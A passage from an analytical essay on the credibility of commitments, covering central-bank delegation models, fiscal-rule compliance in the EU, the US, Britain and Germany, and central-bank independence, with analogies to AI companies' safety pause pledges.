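When people foresee how the banker will behave, inflation averages k/w, and a shock of size z reduces employment by z × w/(1 + w). Suppose k is 2 and society's weight, χ, is 1. A banker who shared that weight would produce average inflation of 2, and a shock of size 1 would lower employment by 0.5. A stricter banker with a weight of 4 would be more believable in ordinary times, with average inflation of 0.5, but would do worse in a crisis, because the same shock would lower employment by 0.8.

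Rogoff found that the ideal central banker gives inflation more weight than society does, but not infinite weight. A slightly stricter banker lowers inflation while still responding to shocks almost as society would choose, but each further increase in strictness does more harm to those responses. By the same reasoning, an AI company might do well to let trustees who worry more about safety than the public does decide on a pause, though not trustees who would never agree to resume. How much more they should worry depends on how often pausing would turn out to be a serious mistake.

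### Putting a price on overriding the rule

The economist Susanne Lohmann suggested a way to keep most of the benefit of a strict central banker without the poor response to a crisis. In her 1992 model, the government appoints a banker stricter than itself but can override or dismiss the banker at a fixed cost. The public forms its expectations, a shock arrives, the banker sets policy, and the government then decides whether to change it. Changing the policy would be worth the cost after a very large shock, but after a small one the two disagree only slightly, so the banker can do as they please.

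An example with invented figures shows how the price works. A company has promised a six-month pause if its model reaches some dangerous ability. The company's leaders value the added safety at $200 million, while the public values it at $1 billion. Nobody knows in advance what the pause will cost, because that depends on the market and the competition when the pause is triggered. The leaders keep the promise if the pause costs no more than $200 million plus the price of overriding the promise. The table compares a price of $300 million with one of $1.5 billion, and counts the company's costs as losses to society.

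| Cost of pausing | Override price of $300 million | Override price of $1.5 billion | Better for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| $400 million | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| $900 million | Override | Pause | Pause |
| $1.3 billion | Override | Pause | Override |
| $2.5 billion | Override | Override | Override |

The low price lets the leaders override the promise in a case where the public would want a pause, while the high price makes them pause in a case where the cost exceeds the benefit. A price of $800 million would lead to the right decision in every row, because it equals the part of the public's benefit that the leaders ignore. The leaders also don't have to prove what a pause would cost, because paying the price shows that the cost is high. Invoking an escape clause with a vaguely worded condition doesn't show this.

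The right price depends heavily on the assumption about costs. If most of the company's loss were sales that went to a rival, society would lose much less than the company did, and the right price would be higher.

A high price also protects the promise from a change of leadership. At the low price, a successor who places no value on the added safety would override the promise in the $400 million case as well, where the original leaders would have paused. At the high price, nothing in the table changes, as long as the successor can't abolish the price.

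In Lohmann's model, the government never overrides the banker, because the banker anticipates the threat and gives way just enough to make an override not worth it. Suppose trustees controlled the company's pause and could shorten it, with the costs and benefits shrinking in proportion. In the $2.5 billion case, the longest pause leaders would accept without dismissing the trustees would be just under four months at the high price and about three and a half weeks at the low price. At either price, outsiders would see trustees order a pause and keep their jobs. A body that nobody has ever overruled may therefore be independent, or it may have learned to limit its decisions to what leaders will accept.

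### Who can take the decision back

These calculations take the penalty for an override as given, but somebody has to set it and could presumably change it later. McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) made this objection to the whole literature on delegation. A government that can't commit itself to low inflation can sign a contract that rewards its central bank for low inflation, but it will later be tempted not to enforce the contract. The government and the bank, taken together, still have the commitment problem, which such contracts "merely relocate".

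The same paper also challenges the idea that flexibility and commitment conflict. A central bank can respond strongly to economic ups and downs and still keep average inflation low, because it chooses the size of its responses and the average separately. McCallum concluded that a bank could avoid excessive inflation without any device to bind it. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, however, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues model a bank that cannot commit and find that it does much worse than one that targets inflation. Even if McCallum is right about central banks, his argument doesn't help much with a one-off pause, which has no average to maintain.

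One reply to the relocation objection is to make delegation hard to reverse. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, found only partial support for this reply. Delegation does nothing for credibility if the government can freely replace the banker. Making replacement difficult improves outcomes where policy would otherwise have been poor, but it also makes the best policy harder to sustain. This is probably because a banker who is hard to replace softens the punishment for a broken promise, and reputation depends on that punishment. Making delegation hard to reverse is therefore a useful backup for a promise-maker with a weak reputation, but may hinder one with a strong reputation.

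Delay is another way to make reversal harder, but it works better against some temptations than others. A government gains from surprise inflation only while people still expect stable prices. If changing the central bank's law takes a year, everyone will have adjusted before the government can act, and it will gain nothing. Delay would be less reliable for a company that had to give six months' notice before taking a decision back from its trustees. The notice period would protect a six-month pause if the company gave notice only when the pause began, but not a two-year pause or any pause the leaders foresaw six months ahead.

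A government may also leave the central bank alone because it benefits from the bank's independence. In *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank* (Dziuda and Pflueger, 2026), voters use unemployment and inflation to judge the government's competence, and a bank that is tough on inflation improves the government's chance of re-election. Governments then prefer a central banker even stricter than would be best for society. If this is right, McCallum's objection is weaker, because those who could take the decision back would prefer not to. An AI company's leaders would need some comparable benefit from their trustees, such as customers who pay more for a product that an independent body has approved. They would also need to keep receiving that benefit during an expensive pause, which is harder to imagine.

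The people to whom a decision is delegated also leave office. Canetg (2021) points out that committees usually set monetary policy, that their members serve limited terms, and that later members can overturn earlier members' commitments. A leader who can fill vacancies can therefore regain control of a decision without changing the rules or incurring any penalty for an override. If nine trustees serve nine-year terms, with one term ending each year, appointing a majority takes five years. If all nine terms end together, it takes one round of appointments.

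## The compliance record of fiscal rules

Governments have been making promises about their future budgets for long enough that economists can count how many they kept. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses the latest edition of the International Monetary Fund's dataset and reports that 122 economies had at least one fiscal rule at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2000. Around a hundred countries cap the deficit, about as many cap the debt, 61 limit spending and 21 limit revenue. The average country has 2.8 rules. Sixty-seven countries have only national rules, 21 have only those of a larger body such as the European Union, and 34 have both.

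### How often governments keep them

The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission on budget policy, keeps a database of compliance with EU fiscal rules. Larch and Santacroce (2020) introduced it in *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules*, with scores for 28 countries from 1998 to 2019. They compared each year's accounts with four limits and ignored the many exceptions that EU law allows. A country complies with the deficit rule if its deficit is at most 3 percent of GDP, or exceeds that by no more than half a percentage point for a single year. It complies with the debt rule if its debt is below 60 percent of GDP, or if the excess has been shrinking by a twentieth a year. The structural balance rule applies to the deficit after removing one-off measures and the effects of booms and recessions. The expenditure rule limits spending growth to roughly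 the economy's long-run growth rate.

| Rule | 1998–2007 | 2008–2011 | 2012–2019 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 67% | 33% | 77% | 64% |
| Debt | 80% | 59% | 61% | 69% |
| Structural balance | 43% | 34% | 56% | 46% |
| Expenditure | 31% | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| All four | 55% | 42% | 61% | 55% |

Some of these scores are hypothetical, because they cover years before a country joined the EU or before a rule existed. Compliance ranged from at least two-thirds of cases in Sweden, Denmark and Luxembourg to a third or less in France, Italy, Greece and Portugal.

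In 2007, when tax revenue was plentiful and the limits were easy to meet, more than 80 percent of EU countries were keeping the deficit and debt rules. When the financial crisis came, compliance with the deficit rule fell to 33 percent. For a promise that matters only when it is hard to keep, the 33 percent figure is a better guide than the 64 percent average. It is a harsh measure, though, because tax revenue falls in a recession whatever a government does, and borrowing more is often sensible then.

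Compliance with the deficit rule did improve once in bad economic conditions, between 2011 and 2013. Most EU countries were then under a formal EU correction procedure or a rescue programme, and lenders were also pressing them. So governments can keep a difficult promise under pressure from those they depend on.

The worldwide record is similar. Between 2004 and 2024, according to Alonso and colleagues, countries exceeded their deficit limits 47 percent of the time and their debt limits 44 percent of the time. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, more than 80 percent of countries with a deficit limit exceeded it. Not all of these overruns were unlawful, because many governments had suspended their rules under an escape clause and some limits apply only from a future date.

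The EU secretariat has since extended its scores to 2025, and had to change its definitions because the EU changed the rules. Under the definitions in the European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker*, a country with debt of 140 percent of GDP had to reduce it by about 4 percentage points a year until 2024, but by only 1 point a year from 2025. If its debt fell by 2 points every year, it would breach the rule in 2024 and comply in 2025. For a country at 65 percent, the new requirement is stricter, at half a point instead of a quarter. Comparing compliance before and after a rule change is therefore a poor way to tell whether governments became more careful.

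### Whether broken rules still restrain governments

A fiscal rule may restrain a government even when the government breaks it. Reuter (2015), in *National numerical fiscal rules*, looked for this effect in 23 national rules in 11 EU countries between 1994 and 2012. Governments complied in only about half of the years, but when a country had missed its limit the year before, the figure covered by the rule tended to move back towards the limit. Reuter concluded that the limits serve as a benchmark for politicians and the public even when governments miss them.

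Some of that movement would have happened anyway, because deficits shrink when a recession ends. Alonso and colleagues estimate that a country above its deficit limit keeps 58 percent of its distance from its usual position the next year, compared with 79 percent for a country within the limit. If deficits simply drifted back to normal, the two figures should be about the same. The gap fits Reuter's account, but it would also appear if crises tend to push deficits up suddenly and then pass.

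A deeper problem is that governments choose whether to have a rule. Suppose a country's voters become worried about debt and elect a party that cuts the deficit and adopts a deficit limit. Anyone who compares the country with its neighbours will credit the limit with a reduction the voters brought about. Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018), in *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?*, combined the results of 30 studies to see how much this matters. Taken at face value, the studies show that rules restrain budgets, but the effect is weaker in those that deal explicitly with governments' reasons for adopting a rule. The 2016 version also found that journal articles reported restraining and statistically significant effects more often than working papers did, which suggests that disappointing results tended to stay unpublished. When both problems are allowed for, the estimated effect is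 not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The rules may still have a real effect that the data are too noisy to establish. Some individual studies report more favorable results. Bergman, Hutchison and Jensen (2015), in *Promoting Sustainable Public Finances*, studied 27 EU countries from 1990 to 2012 and found that rules reduced deficits even where government was inefficient, which counts against the idea that they work only in well-run countries. Nerlich and Reuter, covering the same countries and years, also found an improvement, which was larger where an independent council monitored the budget. But a careful government is also more likely to set up a council, so the same doubt about causation applies.

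The same doubt applies to AI companies. If companies with strict safety frameworks behave more cautiously, the frameworks may be the cause, or people who were already cautious may have written them.

### The United States and the early euro

Averages can't show who made a promise and who had to keep it. For that it is necessary to go through cases.

In December 1985 President Ronald Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set deficit ceilings that fell each year to zero in fiscal year 1991. If the forecast deficit was too high, automatic cuts would follow in every programme that Congress had not exempted. The ceiling for 1986 was $172 billion, and the deficit came to $221 billion. In 1987 Congress and Reagan postponed the balanced budget to 1993 and raised the ceilings for the years in between. The ceiling for 1990 rose from $36 billion to $100 billion, but the deficit that year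 was again $221 billion.

By then George H. W. Bush was president, and meeting the next ceiling would have required automatic cuts of more than $80 billion. In November 1990 he and Congress replaced the ceilings with caps on annual spending and a requirement to pay for new benefits and tax cuts. This was a better rule because Congress decides directly how much to spend, whereas the deficit also depends on the economy. Lawmakers largely respected the caps until the budget reached a surplus in 1998.

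So Reagan himself signed the first rewrite of the promise, less than two years after he signed the original law. Turnover may still have played some part, because control of the Senate had passed from the Republicans to the Democrats in between.

In the 1990s, Helmut Kohl's government in Germany pressed harder than any other in Europe for common deficit limits, because it feared that other countries would borrow too much once they shared a currency. By 2003 Gerhard Schröder had replaced Kohl, and both Germany and France were running deficits above the limit of 3 percent of GDP. The European Commission proposed moving both countries a step closer to sanctions, but on November 25, 2003, the EU's finance ministers refused and suspended the procedure. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension the next year, but neither country paid a fine, and in 2005 the EU's governments rewrote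 the rules to take more account of the economic cycle.

In Germany, a successor seems to have felt less bound by the limits than the leader who agreed to them. France fits that explanation less well, because Jacques Chirac was president both when it agreed to the limits and when it exceeded them, although his prime minister had changed. Yet the two countries behaved in much the same way. The ministers who excused them also had an obvious reason to be lenient, since any of them might need the same treatment later.

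After the euro crisis, the EU made sanctions harder to block. In July 2016 its governments formally found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. Each country could have faced a fine of up to 0.2 percent of GDP, but the Commission recommended a fine of zero, and the other governments accepted this in August. Mariano Rajoy, Spain's prime minister since 2011, had missed targets set during his own time in office. Portugal had missed its targets under Pedro Passos Coelho, but António Costa had replaced him in November 2015 and would have had to pay. A penalty attached to the country survives a change of government, but it also gives the new government a sympathetic reason to ask for leniency, because its predecessor broke the rules.

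### Britain's changing rules

British chancellors, who run the finance ministry, have mostly rewritten their rules. In 1997 Gordon Brown promised to borrow only for investment over an economic cycle, and to keep net debt below 40 percent of GDP. In 2005 his Treasury decided that the cycle had begun in 1997, two years earlier than it had thought, which made the first promise easier to meet. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, his successor Alistair Darling suspended both rules. Brown was by then prime minister, so the rules were suspended under the same politician who had introduced them.

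George Osborne introduced new rules in 2010 and tightened them several times. In October 2015 Parliament approved his commitment to an overall budget surplus by 2019–20. He gave it up in July 2016, about a week after the vote to leave the European Union. Philip Hammond, Sajid Javid, Rishi Sunak and Jeremy Hunt each set or proposed different rules over the next six years. In October 2024, after a change of governing party, Rachel Reeves brought in another set. She promised to cover day-to-day spending with revenue and switched to a measure of debt that also counts financial assets such as student loans, which left more room to borrow for investment. She kept these rules in her budget of November 2025.

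Many of the British rules have applied only to a forecast three to five years ahead, with a deadline that moves forward each year. A chancellor can then comply by announcing spending cuts for after the next election, leaving them to whoever holds the job later, who can write a new rule. Alonso and colleagues mention Britain as an example of why a deficit above the eventual limit need not legally breach the rule.

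Because each new chancellor could easily choose new rules, few had to decide whether to break an old one. A list of breaches therefore makes the British record look better than it is. Lenders have also seen several rules replaced, so announcing a new one probably does less to persuade them.

### Germany's constitutional debt brake

In 2009 Angela Merkel's coalition of the two largest parties tried to prevent this by writing a borrowing limit, known as the debt brake, into Germany's constitution. It limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP. Changing it takes two-thirds of the votes in both chambers of parliament, so it is entrenched in the strict sense. Under an escape clause, a majority of all members of the lower house can allow more borrowing in a natural disaster or an emergency beyond the state's control.

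For most of the next decade the economy grew, interest rates fell, and the federal government ran balanced budgets or surpluses. The pandemic was the first hard test, in 2020. Merkel was still chancellor, and her government used the escape clause, as the rule allowed.

Olaf Scholz, who had been Merkel's finance minister, succeeded her in December 2021. Parliament had authorised €60 billion of emergency pandemic borrowing that was still unused. Early in 2022 Scholz's coalition moved the authorisation into a fund for climate and energy projects, and booked it to the previous year, when the escape clause was in force. Conservative opposition members of parliament sued. On November 15, 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court declared the transfer void, partly because the government had not shown how climate spending would deal with the pandemic emergency. The government then declared an emergency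 for 2023, with the year nearly over. A dispute about suspending the limit again helped bring down the coalition in November 2024.

The conservatives, led by Friedrich Merz, promised in their manifesto to keep the debt brake. They won the election of February 23, 2025. Within two weeks Merz had agreed with the Social Democrats to loosen it, citing doubts about American support for Europe's defence. The plan exempted defence and security spending above 1 percent of GDP, allowed the states a small deficit, and created a €500 billion infrastructure fund outside the limit.

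The two parties lacked a two-thirds majority, so they needed the Greens. Even with the Greens, they would have had only 413 seats in the newly elected house, seven short of the 420 required. The old house could still meet until the new one convened on March 25. Opponents asked the Constitutional Court to stop the old house from meeting, but failed. On March 18 the outgoing members passed the amendment with 512 votes, more than the 489 required, and the upper chamber approved it three days later.

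For sixteen years, entrenchment prevented any governing coalition from removing the limit by an ordinary vote, and the court's ruling cost the Scholz government €60 billion in planned spending. In return for their votes for the final change, the Greens secured €100 billion of the new fund for climate projects. This concession resembles the override cost in Lohmann's model of central banks, although here it went to a party whose consent the others needed.

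However, the two-thirds requirement could not guarantee that the newly elected legislators would be the ones voting. It now protects the looser rule, because a future government would need the same two-thirds majority to remove the defence exemption. Entrenchment preserves whatever text is in force, so an AI company that entrenched a weak safety policy would make it harder for a more careful successor to improve it.

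The government set up a commission to propose a more lasting reform. In July 2026, n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) reported that its members could not agree and that the finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, would receive three different proposals. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026) reported that the governing parties were also divided.

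### The European Union since 2024

The EU rewrote its common fiscal rules again in 2024. The limits of 3 percent of GDP for deficits and 60 percent for debt stayed, but each country now follows its own spending path, set out in a plan for adjusting its finances over four or seven years. An incoming government can ask to submit a new plan. The EU thus openly accepts that a new government may not feel bound by the old one's plan, but the replacement needs EU approval.

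Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase* (October 2025) reported the Board's complaint that the Commission relaxed its surveillance in 2024, during the changeover to new rules, although the old ones still applied. A company that replaces one safety policy with another could leave a similar gap if its staff stop following the old requirements before the new ones take effect.

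In 2025 the Commission responded to an emergency by inviting countries to use an escape clause in the new rules to borrow up to an extra 1.5 percent of GDP a year for defence until 2028. The EU's governments activated it for fifteen countries in July and for Germany in October. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility* reported that by June 2026 Estonia and Latvia had used all of their allowance, and that the Commission wanted to let countries spend a further 0.6 percent of GDP on the energy transition over 2026 to 2028. The Board's chair, Pieter Hasekamp, thought the geopolitical case for the energy spending was less obvious than the case for defence. The European Fiscal Board (2026) advised governments to stick to their spending paths.

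In its *Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Autumn Package*, the European Commission expected the escape clauses to leave deficits and debt higher in 2028 than countries had planned, which would require further savings in the next round of plans. By then, many of the governments that used the clause will have faced an election. In a 2026 survey by the EU IFI Network, which represents national budget watchdogs, those in nine of 27 countries found it implausible that their country's debt would be falling by the end of the adjustment period.

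The Commission still acts on some ordinary breaches. In June 2026 it said it would propose a correction procedure against Bulgaria (The Brussels Times, *EU flags Bulgaria’s budget deficit as excessive, sharpens fiscal scrutiny*, 2026). Bulgaria's deficit had passed the limit of 3 percent of GDP in 2025. Germany, Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia were below the limit that year but planned to exceed it in 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

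### How the promises failed

The table sorts the main episodes by what the governments did and by whether the promise had changed hands.

| Episode | Who made the promise | Who faced the cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1987 | Reagan | Reagan, with a new Senate majority | Rewrite after a breach |
| United States, 1990 | Reagan | Bush | Rewrite |
| Germany, 2003 | Kohl | Schröder | Breach, then rewrite |
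| France, 2003 | Chirac | Chirac | Breach, then rewrite |
| Spain, 2016 | Rajoy | Rajoy | Breach, fine waived |
| Portugal, 2016 | Passos Coelho | Costa | Breach, fine waived |
| Britain, 2008 | Brown | Darling, under Brown | Rewrite |
| Britain, 2016 | Osborne | Osborne | Rewrite |
| Germany, 2020 | Merkel | Merkel | Escape clause |
| Germany, 2022–23 | Merkel | Scholz | Creative accounting, stopped by the court |
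| Germany, 2025 | Merkel | The outgoing parliament, at Merz's urging | Rewrite |

In about half of these episodes, including those involving Reagan, Chirac, Rajoy and Osborne, the same leader made the promise and later dropped or suspended it. The list can't be used to estimate how much turnover matters, because it consists of famous failures and leaves out the quiet years in which a new government kept an old rule. But it does rule out turnover as the main reason promises fail.

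Creative accounting makes a government appear to meet a limit while its real finances stay much the same. It appears only once in the table because it rarely causes a public crisis. In 1989 the American government moved a military payday from the start of one fiscal year to the end of the previous one, when the earlier year's deficit no longer counted towards that year's cuts. A payment of 37.5 billion francs from France Télécom helped France meet the entry conditions for the euro in 1997, and in return the state took on the company's future pension costs. Since the pandemic, Costa Rica has excluded certain public bodies from its fiscal rule, one of several ways Alonso and colleagues found that governments tried to comply.

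Governments can also use forecasts to get around a fiscal rule. *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?* (Reuter, 2017) cites earlier research finding that governments in danger of passing the EU's 3 percent deficit limit tended to publish forecasts that were too optimistic. The bias was smaller in countries with independent forecasters. Similarly, an AI company that runs its own tests for dangerous abilities can choose easier tests or interpret ambiguous results in its own favour, and so never reach the point at which it would have to pause.

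A change of leadership can expose misreporting. Greece's reported deficits for several past years rose sharply after a new government audited its predecessor's accounts in 2004. In October 2009 another new government announced that the year's deficit would exceed 12 percent of GDP, although officials had forecast 3.7 percent that spring. New ministers gain from blaming their predecessors, and a new chief executive might have the same reason to reveal that earlier safety tests were weak, while a long-serving incumbent has no such motive.

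Governments responded to the pandemic mainly by using escape clauses. According to IMF data, 52 were active in 2020, 36 in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Most governments therefore returned to their rules, at least formally, but some took years to do so, and the rules were not always the same. Between 2020 and 2024, more than two-thirds of countries changed at least one rule, and nearly half loosened their targets. The eight countries of the West African Economic and Monetary Union suspended their common rules in April 2020. The agreement behind the rules then expired, and the members have not formally restored it.

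Escape clauses, which let governments temporarily exceed a fiscal limit, were easiest to abuse when they didn't specify how the exception would end. Many don't require governments to publish a plan for returning to the limit. An AI company that wrote an exception to its safety commitments for a race with a reckless rival would need to specify in advance who decides that the race has begun and what would end the exception.

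### Which rules governments keep

Reuter's 2017 study is the most detailed comparison of design features, covering 51 national rules in 20 EU countries between 1995 and 2015. Governments complied in 51 percent of the years. They kept debt rules 88 percent of the time, spending rules 45 percent and deficit rules 35 percent. Debt changes slowly, so a country that starts well below its ceiling can stay there for many years with little effort. The high compliance rate for debt rules is therefore weak evidence of discipline. An AI company's record of keeping its safety promises is weak evidence for the same reason if the company has never come near its own danger threshold.

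After accounting for differences between countries and rules, Reuter found that compliance was about 29 percentage points higher where there was an early warning system, meaning that somebody monitors the budget during the year and warns of a breach before it happens. Independent enforcement was even more strongly associated with compliance, at about 47 points for each step on a scale that runs from no enforcement body, through a government ministry, to an independent authority or parliament. That is implausibly large for the effect of one feature, and it falls to 27 points when Reuter compares rules only within the same country. The estimate also rests on few examples, because an independent body enforced the rule in only about 13 percent of the observations. Still, the models of delegation would predict an association in this direction.

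Governments complied 61 percent of the time where a breach led to automatic sanctions or corrections, and 43 percent where the law set no consequence, but the difference disappears once Reuter accounts for the other features. A likely reason is that governments do not reliably impose these sanctions, as in the case of Spain and Portugal. Alonso and colleagues find a benefit that doesn't depend on punishment. In countries that adopted rules with corrections specified in advance, borrowing costs relative to a safe benchmark fell by about 0.75 percentage points within a year, compared with similar countries. Lenders apparently give some weight to a promise that specifies what happens if it is broken.

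Small tolerances also shape behaviour. From 2011 the EU broadly accepted shortfalls of up to 0.5 percent of GDP against two of its fiscal rules. Larch and Santacroce found that shortfalls then clustered around 0.5 percent, as if governments had adopted the tolerance as their new target.

Governments in Reuter's data kept fiscal rules in coalition agreements, which are only political deals between the parties in office, 56 percent of the time. They kept rules in constitutions 53 percent of the time and rules in ordinary law 51 percent. The advantage of the less formal rules is much larger in the regression. Reuter's explanation is that parties may be more willing to keep a promise they negotiated themselves than one they inherited.

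This is about as close as the fiscal evidence comes to measuring what happens when a promise's maker leaves, and it is fragile. The pattern appears only when Reuter's regression includes the rule's other features, and is close to zero when legal status is examined without them. A coalition agreement also ends with the coalition, so no successor has to keep it. That alone could raise the compliance rate, and it would be a poor reason to prefer such agreements for a danger that may be ten years away. But political commitments, which are tied to their makers just as closely, had the lowest compliance of all, at 43 percent.

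If ownership does matter, one remedy is to have successors adopt the promise as their own. A company could require a new chief executive to reaffirm its safety policy in public on taking office, or to state which parts they reject. The fiscal data don't test this, but the EU does something similar by allowing new governments to submit their own plans.

Alonso and colleagues scored fiscal rules on their legal basis, monitoring, enforcement and flexibility, and found that, overall, countries with higher-scoring rules tend to exceed their deficit limits by less. The link is statistically significant in advanced economies but not in the rest. Reuter found lower compliance where many parties share power.

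### A promise that comes due once

Reuter found that budgets move back towards a limit after missing it. This gives little reason to trust a pause pledge that has to be kept only once, because a company that has released a dangerous model's weights can't take them back the following year.

Outsiders learn little from compliance with a limit that has not been tested, as the German debt brake shows. In 2019 the rule was ten years old and the federal government had complied comfortably. The constitution, a strong court and broad public support all protected it, so an observer would have had good grounds to call it credible. Over the next six years, German governments suspended it, tried to get around it and then amended it. A safety promise with a distant trigger could go untested for just as long, and outsiders could infer almost nothing from its record about what the people responsible for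 it would do once the trigger was reached.

Another limitation of the main databases is that Larch and Santacroce and the IMF's economists score countries, so their averages mix governments that wrote a rule with governments that inherited it. Separating the two would require matching each year's result to the party that adopted the rule, then adjusting for inherited rules being older and more likely to have been through a recession. Even then, a drop in compliance after a change of government would be hard to interpret, because voters often replace governments in bad economic years, when budget limits are hardest to keep.

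## Independent institutions under changing governments

Governments kept their budget limits more often when an independent body enforced them. But a new government may be able to dismiss the people who run such a body, cut its funding or repeal the law that established it. Central banks have faced this risk for longer than most independent bodies, and economists have spent decades studying what protects them.

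### Measuring independence

A central bank is independent if it can set interest rates without the government's permission. The simplest way to measure this is to read the law. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti) scored the laws of 72 countries over four decades from 0 to 1. The score depended on how long the governor serves and who can dismiss them, who makes the final decisions on policy, whether stable prices are the bank's main goal, and how freely the government can borrow from the bank. Limits on borrowing made up half of the score, because a government that can make the bank pay for its deficits has little need to control the governor.

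Laws are a poor guide to a central bank's independence in countries where people ignore them. In Argentina the central bank governor's legal term was four years, but by custom governors offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often governors left. If a bank has more than about one new governor every four years, governors are probably coming and going with governments. The score for legal independence predicted inflation fairly well in rich countries but not in developing countries, where the turnover of governors did predict it.

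Low turnover can also mislead, because an obedient governor keeps the job. Before the 1972 election, President Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chair of the Federal Reserve, to keep interest rates low. Burns largely complied, and stayed in the job until 1978. The economist Thomas Drechsel has estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises American prices by roughly 8 percent. A count of dismissals would miss this. It would also distinguish poorly between central banks today. According to Central Banking's *Median bank has had four governors in past 20 years*, most of the 28 banks in a 2022 survey had had three, four or five governors in the previous 20 years, which is at or below the rate that suggests political control.

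### Whether independence lowers inflation

The best-known evidence on central bank independence is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared 16 rich countries. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3 percent between 1955 and 1988. Spain and New Zealand had the least independent banks and average inflation of about 8 percent. Across all 16 countries, the correlation between independence and inflation was about −0.84, which is very strong for a comparison of this kind. Independence had little visible effect on growth or unemployment, so it seemed to lower inflation without a downside, and many governments adopted it over the next decade.

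But, as with fiscal rules, the public's attitudes may explain both central bank independence and low inflation. Germans, for example, remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. In the 1990s, Adam Posen argued more specifically that banks and other financial firms protect a central bank's independence because inflation hurts them, and that a central bank can be tough on inflation only as long as it has their support. When Posen added a measure of the financial sector's political strength, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly objects that studies linking independence to low inflation may have found only the proximate cause. It also criticises them for turning legal wording into numbers and for mixing years of fixed and floating exchange rates.

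Posen also tested more directly whether people believe an independent bank's promise to bring inflation down. If they do, they should quickly moderate their wage demands and prices, so the bank should be able to lower inflation with less unemployment. Posen found no sign of this in rich countries. Independent banks may keep inflation low because they are willing to cause economic pain, not because people believe their promises. For safety commitments, this suggests that outsiders start to trust an independent body only after they have seen it do something unpopular.

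Later researchers followed countries over time, which removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its history. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found that making a central bank independent lowered inflation mainly in countries where politicians faced moderate constraints. The reform changed little where courts and legislatures already restrained politicians, because policy had been reasonable before, and politicians who faced almost no restraint ignored the new law. The paper also found some evidence that governments that lost control of the money supply spent more instead.

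A safety committee at an AI company might follow the same pattern, doing the most good where the board only partly restrains the chief executive. It would add little where the board already restrains the chief executive well, and a founder who controls the board could ignore it. The seesaw effect is also a risk, because leaders who can't release a model to the public might use it more heavily inside the company.

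Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* builds an index that records each change in central bank law in 154 countries from 1972 to 2017. Most reforms gave central banks more independence. Countries were more likely to reform when they needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or wanted to join a monetary union, so some governments limited their own power over the central bank because outsiders insisted. This partly answers Posen, since public dislike of inflation can't explain a reform that a lender demanded. The answer is only partial because a country in an IMF programme is usually changing many other policies at the same time.

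### When governments remove governors

Protecting central bank governors from dismissal should reduce inflation if turnover causes inflation, but inflation may also cause turnover, because governments dismiss governors who have failed. Dreher, de Haan and Sturm (2007), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?*, studied 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. They found that a governor was more likely to be replaced in a year with an election, political instability or high inflation, and near the end of a term. Once they allowed for the effect of inflation on turnover, turnover no longer explained differences in inflation between countries.

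Turkey shows more clearly what removing a central bank governor can do, because the order of events is known. In 2001, during a financial crisis and under an IMF programme, Turkey gave its central bank legal independence. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became prime minister in 2003 and for years mostly left this arrangement alone, and inflation fell below 10 percent. He came to believe that high interest rates cause inflation, and in 2018, as president, he gave himself the power to replace the governor by decree. He dismissed one governor in July 2019 and another in November 2020. The third, Naci Ağbal, raised the main interest rate to 19 percent in March 2021, and Erdoğan dismissed him two days later. The lira fell by about 8 percent on the next trading day. The new governor cut the rate to 14 percent by December, and in October 2022 inflation passed 85 percent, although the war in Ukraine had also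 pushed up energy prices.

Erdoğan inherited the arrangement, and it lasted more than a decade after he took office. It failed once he had changed his mind and gathered enough power to act on it. A new leader can therefore break an inherited promise long after taking office.

### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve has stronger protection. Its board has seven governors who serve 14-year terms, with one term ending every two years. A president who waits for terms to end can appoint two governors in four years, but needs four for a majority. Governors often leave early, which lets a president appoint more of them sooner. The president also doesn't appoint the heads of the regional Federal Reserve banks, who hold five of the twelve votes on interest rates.

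Donald Trump, who had chosen Jerome Powell as Federal Reserve chair in his first term, spent much of 2025 demanding that Powell cut interest rates. In August 2025 a federal housing official accused Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of having committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board, which she denies. Trump announced that he was dismissing her, which no president had done to a governor before. Cook sued, and the courts let her stay in office while the case went on.

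In January 2026 Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell disclosed that prosecutors had subpoenaed the Fed about the cost of renovating its headquarters. A judge twice threw out the subpoenas, finding that the investigation was meant to push Powell into cutting rates or resigning. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, refused to let the Senate confirm Powell's replacement until the investigation ended, according to Axios' *DOJ drops criminal probe into Fed chair Jerome Powell* (2026). The Justice Department dropped the investigation in April. Powell then announced that he would stay on as an ordinary governor after his term as chair, which denied Trump a vacancy. No chair had done this since Marriner Eccles in 1948, according to Axios' *Powell to remain as Fed governor, denying Trump a key vacancy* (2026). Powell's term as governor runs until January 2028.

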